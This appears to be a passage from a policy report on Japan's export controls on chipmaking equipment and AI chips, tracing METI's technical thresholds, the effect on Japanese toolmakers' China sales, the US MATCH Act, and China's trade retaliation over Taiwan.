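Five of the items are useful only with EUV lithography. They include protective covers for EUV masks, which Mitsui Chemicals makes, and equipment for producing those covers. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the controls on these items mainly hinder any Chinese attempt to develop EUV independently.

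Two of the etching items concern gate-all-around transistors, the kind Rapidus is trying to make. Making them requires etching away silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and METI's ordinance covers machines that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. China's foundries were not yet making these transistors in 2023. Much of the list thus covered machines that Chinese fabs would want later, which helps explain why Nishimura expected little immediate damage to sales.

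### One coefficient and the 45nm limit

The rule for immersion scanners, the lithography machines that print through water, depends on a formula for the smallest feature a scanner can print:

resolution = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The coefficient *k* reflects how far the fab has refined its process, and its physical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25. A typical immersion scanner uses 193nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35.

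- With *k* = 0.35, its resolution is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50nm.
- With *k* = 0.25, its resolution is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36nm.

Japan already controlled scanners with a resolution of 45nm or less, but it calculated resolution using a coefficient of 0.35, which put the typical immersion scanner above the limit. For its new item, METI kept the 45nm limit but lowered the coefficient to 0.25, which brought that scanner under control.

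Under the old test, a 193nm scanner needed a licence only if its numerical aperture was at least 1.50. Immersion scanners, which print through water, cannot exceed about 1.44, so the old test could never have caught one. METI's new test lowered the threshold to 1.07. That covers practically all immersion scanners on the market but no older dry ones, whose lenses work in air and cannot exceed 1. Nikon is the only Japanese company that makes immersion scanners.

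METI later narrowed the rule. Since September 2024, a scanner covered by the 0.25 test has needed a licence only if its overlay error is 2.4nm or less, according to METI's explanation of the revision. Overlay is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. It matters most when a fab without EUV exposes the same layer several times, because each exposure has to line up with the last. CISTEC had asked for an overlay limit in April 2023.

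### Dutch and American rules

The Dutch government introduced its own licensing rule in September 2023, also without naming China. The rule applied to protective covers for EUV masks, some deposition machines, and only those immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5nm or less. Japan's scanner rule was therefore stricter for a year, although the Dutch one mattered far more commercially because ASML dominates the market. In September 2024 the Dutch extended their rule to two older ASML models, while METI added its 2.4nm limit, saying it wanted a level playing field.

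Japan's deposition controls were at first broader than the American ones. CISTEC estimated that one of Japan's 11 deposition items alone covered at least 95% of what the United States had listed in its equivalent category. The other ten had no counterpart in the American category.

By 2025 the wording of the Japanese and American rules had also converged. Japan's new item on wafer inspection covers machines for 300mm wafers that can detect defects of 21nm or less and have one of four kinds of light or electron source. The American rule has the same thresholds, including an electron-beam resolution of 1.65nm, though CISTEC (2026) cautions exporters not to assume that the two rules match. The United States published its rule in December 2024, about two months before Japan published its draft. That month it also extended its controls to many foreign-made machines, but exempted Japan and the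 Netherlands.

Servicing is the largest remaining difference. A modern fab needs constant maintenance from its suppliers, so withdrawing engineers can hurt fabs that already have their machines. The United States bars American companies from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs without a licence. ASML has needed Dutch licences for some of its repairs and spare parts. Japan controls parts for the listed machines, the software that runs them, and the know-how for designing or making them, but its 2023 rule did not cover repair know-how. When METI added gate-all-around manufacturing know-how in 2024, it exempted information used to maintain tools. Japanese engineers can therefore still do a lot of work in Chinese fabs that American engineers had to give up.

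### What METI added in 2024 and 2025

The September 2024 revision changed the thresholds for seven of the original items. It also extended the controls to process recipes for gate-all-around chips and to electron microscopes that can photograph a chip in enough detail to copy its layout.

In January 2025 METI proposed controls on 21 more items, some of them for quantum computing, and the changes took effect on 28 May 2025. The proposal was more technically specific than earlier rules, according to *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. METI's guide to the changes lists new controls on etching, deposition, annealing, cleaning and inspection machines, finished EUV masks, and some chip-design software.

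Several of the additions close gaps. One covers equipment that upgrades an immersion scanner past the thresholds and, according to CISTEC's April 2026 guide, anything designed to make a controlled scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour. Another tightens control of imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist like a stamp. Canon sells it as a cheaper alternative to EUV. A third covers machines that etch the vertical connections through a silicon chip. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, need those connections.

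The 2025 rule also covers AI chips. A chip needs a licence if it can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its "total processing performance" is at least 6,000. This score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. METI gives the example of a chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which scores 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores about 5,000, which is below the threshold, while its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800. Japan makes hardly any such chips today, but the rule would apply to any exported by Rapidus or the 3nm plant in Kumamoto.

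METI appears not to have changed the content of the controls between mid-July and early November 2026, according to TIMEWELL, a company that sells compliance software.

### Sales to China rose before they fell

Japanese toolmakers sold more to China than ever after the 2023 controls. One early forecast, Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*, had predicted that SMIC, China's leading foundry, and the memory maker YMTC would be unable to buy the tools they needed for advanced chips.

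Tokyo Electron, the largest of them, earned about ¥0.5 trillion in China in the year to March 2023, about a quarter of its revenue. The controls were in force for most of the next year, but its revenue there rose to about ¥0.8 trillion, and then to about ¥1 trillion in the year to March 2025. China provided more than 40% of the company's revenue in that last year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

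The combined China sales of Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai Electric fell in the year to March 2026, the first decline on record, according to Nikkei's tally. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) gives the fall as 10%. 齐's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026) gives 10% in the headline but 12% in the text, with sales of ¥1.47 trillion. That implies sales of about ¥1.63-1.67 trillion the year before.

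Much of the earlier boom had little to do with the listed machines, because Chinese companies were building fabs for older chips (28nm and above), and most equipment for those remained unrestricted. They also had good reason to buy early in case the rules tightened. In January 2026 ASML called the recent level of Chinese demand abnormally high, which suggests some stockpiling, though the amount is unknown.

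Chinese competition is the usual explanation for the decline. The research firm MIR found that Chinese toolmakers' share of domestic spending on front-end equipment, which builds the circuits on the wafer, rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. 凤凰网 reports that their share rose from 10% to 37% in etching, but only from 23% to 30% in cleaning. *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports similar figures from a Chinese consultancy, with Chinese tools accounting for about 23% of new spending and 35% of the machines installed.

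Chinese toolmakers' growing market share can explain only part of the drop. The three front-end companies, Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, lost nearly 20% of their China sales in one year, while China's total equipment market was flat at about $49 billion in 2025. If the Chinese share rose steadily from 10% to 21% over four years, it gained about three percentage points a year, which in a flat market would cut foreign suppliers' sales by less than 4%. Even if the whole gain had come in 2025, their sales would have fallen by only 12%. The Japanese firms may have lost more than other foreign suppliers because Tokyo Electron sells a lot of etching equipment. The end of stockpiling probably contributed too.

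Export controls may account for some of the rest. Advantest's China sales grew by about 20% and Disco's by nearly 10%, and both companies mostly sell equipment for testing and cutting up finished wafers, which the 23 items do not cover. But AI has also raised demand for testing. The timing does not suggest that the 2025 additions were the main cause. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 34% in early 2025, before those additions took effect, and then to 27% a year later. Some of that fall reflects growing sales in other countries.

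### Where China's AI computing stands

Sales figures are a poor measure of the controls' success because Japan did not set out to reduce exports of ordinary chipmaking tools. For AI, the more relevant measure is how much computing power China can build with its own chips.

China is still far behind in AI computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. *Huawei Horinger*, from the same research group, Epoch AI, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce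 roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in total.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls, but their estimate measures the combined effect of all restrictions, including those on Nvidia's chips, memory and EUV machines, so it cannot show how much Japan contributed. Huawei's stock of chips is also an imperfect measure of Chinese manufacturing, because TSMC, dealing with an intermediary, unknowingly made many of the processors in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips.

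High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Huawei's production of AI chips more than wafer capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, and 80,000 in 2027. Rapidus is aiming for 25,000, though of much better chips. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors. Epoch AI finds that HBM is limiting Huawei's production, with Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. By then the bigger problem will be the performance of each chip, because Huawei is limited to processes in the 5nm to 7nm range.

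Japan's machines are relevant to both problems, but so are American and Dutch ones. An estimate of Japan's separate share of the credit would not mean much even with perfect data, because each country's controls depend on the others'. If Tokyo Electron had been free to sell an etching machine that its American rival Lam Research could not, the American ban might have achieved little, and Japan's ban would have achieved little if Lam had been free to sell.

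### For and against controlling the machines

Supporters of equipment controls argue that machines are a better target than chips. A smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase, but a lithography scanner is the size of a bus and needs specialists to install it. A few companies in three countries dominate the market for the most advanced tools. Blocking one machine also prevents all the chips it would have made over many years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* credits American and allied equipment controls with keeping SMIC at 7nm. It warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Equipment controls therefore lose much of their value if Washington allows such chip sales.

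One argument against the controls is that they create the competitors they are meant to hold back. *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say that Chinese firms are taking the market share Japan gave up. The newspaper has an obvious interest in discouraging controls, but the mechanism is plausible. Before 2022, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its yield on an untested local machine. Now it has to consider whether its Japanese supplier will be allowed to sell to it next year. That fear affects unrestricted tools too, so Japanese companies can lose sales that METI would have permitted. Chinese toolmakers can then spend the revenue from those sales on developing more advanced machines.

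However, China was subsidising its toolmakers long before 2022 and would have continued without the controls. Their progress is also uneven. 凤凰网 reports that domestic suppliers still have less than 25% of the market in measurement and inspection and in ion implantation, the step that adds impurities to silicon. Their growing share of total spending is weak evidence of progress in the most advanced steps, since Chinese fabs can use local tools for older chips first.

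The controls have probably slowed China's most advanced chipmaking while speeding up its production of ordinary chipmaking tools. The lack of EUV machines, which ASML already could not ship to China in 2019, probably accounts for more of the slowdown than anything on Japan's list. Japan has contributed mainly by stopping its companies from replacing the American suppliers that had to leave. That contribution will shrink as Chinese toolmakers improve, and Japanese companies will not easily win back the customers they have lost.

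## Pressure from Washington and Beijing since 2023

Japan's 2023 export controls did not satisfy Washington, because American toolmakers still faced stricter limits on sales to China than their Japanese rivals did. The United States has pressed Tokyo for tighter controls ever since, first in private talks and now through a bill in Congress. China has threatened to punish Japan if it agrees. Since November 2025 China has also restricted trade with Japan over a separate dispute about Taiwan.

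### How American law reaches Japanese machines

American export controls normally cover goods leaving the United States and foreign goods with enough American content, usually 25% by value. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington also claims control over goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, even if the goods never enter the United States. In 2020 the US Commerce Department used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC then stopped making Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because its fabs relied on American tools and software.

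Almost any chipmaking machine can fall under such a rule because it contains chips. Suppose Tokyo Electron builds an etching machine in Japan from Japanese parts. The machine still needs chips to control its pumps and valves, and their maker probably used American design software or fab equipment. Washington can then claim control over the whole machine. A Japanese company that ignored the claim would risk fines and the loss of its American parts, software and customers, even if METI had approved the sale.

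In 2024 the Biden administration pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of more chipmaking machines and to stop their companies from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. Bloomberg reported that July that American officials had told both governments they might apply the foreign direct product rule if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. Tokyo Electron's shares fell by about 7% in a day.

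When the United States extended its controls to foreign-made machines that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. About two months later, METI proposed its 2025 additions and put more Chinese organisations on its list for extra scrutiny. It did not impose the limits on servicing that Washington had asked for.

Neither government has published a deal, so the main evidence for one is the order of events. If there was one, Japan did fairly well out of it, since METI kept its own licensing system and Japanese companies kept their service business in return for controls that largely matched American ones.

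### The MATCH Act, step by step

The exemption lasts only as long as the Commerce Department wants it to. The MATCH Act would take much of that choice away from the department. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in April 2026 and offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the following procedure:

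1. Within 90 days of the law's enactment, American officials identify the machines and Chinese facilities to control. The machines include at least all immersion scanners and everything in two existing American categories of chipmaking and inspection equipment. Officials can add other tools and components that China does not make in volume to a comparable standard.
2. American diplomats start asking allies at once to adopt matching controls. Allies would have to refuse most sales of the listed machines anywhere in China, and most sales of any chipmaking item to the listed facilities. They would also have to require licences for servicing there.
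3. After 240 days, officials either certify that all the allies have complied or name those that have not. The Commerce Department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. If officials cannot certify this, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on machines from the countries they named. It can do so through the foreign direct product rule, by restricting American components, or by withdrawing exemptions such as Japan's.

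The listed facilities would include China's advanced fabs, restricted plants owned by SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, and the factories of Chinese toolmakers. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt. The law would expire after five years.

To meet the bill's terms, METI would have to refuse sales to China by default instead of deciding case by case, as it does now. METI's ordinance controls machines by their specifications, so Japan would need a new kind of rule to block ordinary tools from going to particular fabs. It would also have to restore the controls that METI lifted in 2024 on less accurate immersion scanners. Because the bill includes Chinese toolmakers, it would affect Japanese companies that sell them pumps, valves and other components, which the 23 items mostly do not cover.

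The June text could hurt Japan even if it complied. The American controls on machine sales would apply only to countries that officials had named, but the clause on servicing has no such limit. If Japan cooperated but the Netherlands refused, Japanese engineers might still need American licences to work in the listed Chinese facilities. American officials could exempt a country that had complied, but they would not have to.

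### Which version is in the defence bill

The deadline has changed since the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which gave allies 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. The original also directed officials to refuse applications to service machines in the listed facilities. The industry objected strongly, and Baumgartner scaled the bill back within two weeks. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that the new draft dropped countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching tools. Tokyo Electron and Lam Research make these tools, which cut deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures. Companies would still need licences for servicing, but officials would no longer have to refuse them.

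The bill's supporters then attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of agreed amendments, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The two chambers then had to agree on a joint text.

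By 3 December they had agreed to include the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who needed to approve it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that partners would have 150 days to align their controls, and that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) also gave 150 days. The 240 days come from the June amendment. The final version therefore seems to combine the original deadline with the softer rule on servicing, although congressional leaders had not released the text when Faisal wrote.

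The bill was not yet law on 7 December. If the president signed it on 20 December, allies would have until 19 May 2027. METI took about four months to turn its 2023 and 2025 drafts into binding rules, so it could probably add machines to its list in time. Rules on servicing and on particular fabs would be harder, because they would require a different approach and perhaps changes beyond METI's ordinance.

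### Dutch protest and Japanese quiet

The Dutch government has openly fought the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policy, and he planned to ask other EU trade ministers for support. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reported on 7 December that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

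Japan does not appear to have run a comparable public campaign, although the bill would apply to Tokyo Electron as well as ASML. One likely reason is that the bill centres on immersion scanners, which are mostly Dutch. Another is that Japan relies on American forces for its defence and especially needs Washington's support during its dispute with China. Tokyo may also be content to let the Dutch argue for changes, since Japan would benefit from any they won without having quarrelled with its ally.

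Japan has been more visible in Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan was among the first to sign its declaration, along with South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign then. Members promise to cooperate on investment and to protect sensitive technology, but the declaration is not binding and does not list machines to control. Pax Silica offers Japan help with the minerals it buys from China, while the MATCH Act, which comes from a different part of the American government, would make Japan give up sales.

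### China's warning over chip controls

Beijing gave its clearest warning about the chip controls in 2024, while Washington was pressing for tighter ones. Bloomberg reported that September that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota, a shareholder in both JASM and Rapidus, privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals that carmakers need. American officials tried to reassure Tokyo by working with it on alternative supplies.

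Japan tightened its controls in 2025 anyway, and China did not respond with a mineral embargo aimed at Japan. But Toyota's fear was reasonable. In April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, China started requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, to any country. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan for several days that spring, reportedly because it lacked parts containing rare earths.

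### The Taiwan dispute

China's measures aimed specifically at Japan began after 7 November 2025, when Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under a 2015 law, such a situation would allow Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. Beijing called her remarks interference in its internal affairs and demanded a retraction. Takaichi refused, saying Japan's position had not changed, but said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and again halted seafood imports. Visits from mainland China in December 2025 were about 45% lower than a year earlier.

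On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and to anyone else who would use them to strengthen Japan's armed forces. The commerce ministry cited Takaichi's remarks. It also warned that it would hold people in other countries responsible if they passed such goods on to Japan. The United States claims similar authority abroad. Japan's government called the ban "absolutely unacceptable" and asked China to withdraw it.

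Beijing said civilian trade would not suffer, but Chinese officials decide which buyers count as civilian, and the list of dual-use goods includes rare earths and other minerals that chip and car companies use. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated that a full cut-off of China's rare earths would cost Japan about ¥660 billion over three months and about ¥2.6 trillion, or 0.4% of GDP, over a year. The January ban was not a full cut-off.

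China then applied the policy to named organisations. On 24 February it put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and barred Chinese companies from sending them dual-use goods. It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watchlist. Exporters can still supply companies on the watchlist, but must apply for individual licences and provide more evidence about how the buyer will use the goods. Beijing said it wanted to stop Japan's "remilitarisation", and Tokyo protested again.

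On 29 June China added 20 more Japanese entities to each list, citing national security and the need for closer oversight of dual-use exports, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026). That brought the total to 80. The companies chosen in February suggest that China was targeting Japan's defence industry rather than its chipmakers, but the two overlap because many Japanese industrial groups do both civilian and military work.

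### The tax on a chipmaking gas

The dispute affected chip materials more directly on 7 January, the day after the dual-use ban, when China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane. Fabs heat this gas so that it breaks down and leaves a thin film of silicon on the wafer. They also combine it with ammonia to deposit silicon nitride, an insulator. The ministry was investigating whether Japanese producers were dumping the gas, meaning selling it in China at unfairly low prices. It cited a complaint by Chinese producers that the price of Japanese imports had fallen by 31% between 2022 and 2024.

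In September China started making importers pay deposits of up to 99.2% while the investigation continued. At the top rate, a buyer of $100,000 worth of gas must deposit another $99,200 with Chinese customs, and may lose it if the final ruling goes against the Japanese supplier. Japan protested (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). The investigation is due to end by January 2027, but the ministry can extend it by six months.

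The deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane should push Chinese fabs towards local suppliers, but they also raise costs for fabs that cannot switch quickly, because chipmakers have to test gas from a new supplier before relying on it. Dichlorosilane is a small product compared with the machines Japan sells to China, so the deposits may matter more as a precedent for other Japanese chip materials.

### Which measures answer which dispute

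China openly tied the January ban to Taiwan and the February lists to Japan's military. Its motive in the dichlorosilane case is less clear. The legal ground is dumping, but the timing suggests a link to Taiwan. The effect also fits China's effort to replace foreign suppliers of chip materials, which would have continued without either dispute. Of these actions, only the 2024 warning was clearly about Japan's chip controls.

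So far Beijing has mainly answered the MATCH Act with words. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its reaction in July, when senators moved to add the act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington had already accused the United States of coercing other countries into a technological blockade, according to Freifeld. If the act passes and Japan complies, Beijing will have to decide whether to carry out the threat it made in 2024. It now has the legal means to do so, because it could add chip companies to lists it created over Taiwan.

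Relaxing its chip controls would bring Tokyo limited gains, because China also wants Takaichi to retract her statement on Taiwan, and more permits for etching machines would not satisfy that demand. China would still object to the chip controls even if the two governments settled their dispute over Taiwan.

### What Japan can withhold and what it needs

Japan's strongest leverage probably comes from materials rather than machines. Its companies make about 90% of the world's photoresist and nearly all of the kind that EUV lithography needs. Fabs use photoresist every day and cannot store it for long, so a cut-off would hurt them within months, while a ban on new machines would mainly affect future capacity. Japan could also withdraw the engineers and spare parts that keep Japanese machines in China running.

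Using that power would cost Japanese suppliers sales. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on resist and two other chip materials bound for South Korea, during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korean chipmakers kept their fabs running, found other suppliers and bought much less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, an etching chemical. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 but did not recover all of the business. China would have a stronger reason to find substitutes and already has a large programme to do so.

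Japan's main weakness is its dependence on China for minerals. China supplied about 90% of Japan's rare earths in 2010, when shipments stopped during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. Japan then built up stockpiles, financed the Australian mining company Lynas and learned to use less. It has since reduced China's share to roughly 60% and is better prepared than most countries. But it still gets nearly all of its heavy rare earths from China, and these are the hardest to replace. Magnets in car motors need them, especially dysprosium and terbium, to keep working at high temperatures.

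Analysts disagree about whether Japan should align fully with Washington. Supporters of the MATCH Act say that restricted goods still reach China when allies' controls differ. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* presents their case that the United States restricted its own companies expecting allies to follow, but the allies only partly did. The argument is strongest for servicing, because licence requirements for new machines do not cover those already in China.

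ChinaTalk also raises a practical objection to a servicing ban. Tokyo Electron and ASML hire Chinese engineers to service their machines in China. If the companies had to leave, those engineers would stay behind and could take their experience to the fabs or to Chinese toolmakers. China would still lack some spare parts and software, so a ban would probably do damage at first, but the damage would fade as the fabs learned to manage without the suppliers.

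Japan also has diplomatic reasons to keep some discretion. As long as METI decides on each licence, Japan can tighten controls when it gets something in return, as it seems to have done in 2024, and can tell Beijing that it is not running an embargo. A presumption of refusal would remove both options. Full alignment would make more sense if Washington offered firm help with minerals in exchange, and the Senate's version of the bill, as introduced, called for positive incentives. But under the June text, officials would only have to assess what incentives they might need, while penalties for non-compliance would be mandatory. Japan would be giving up its discretion in return for a promise of less punishment, and would still face China's response.
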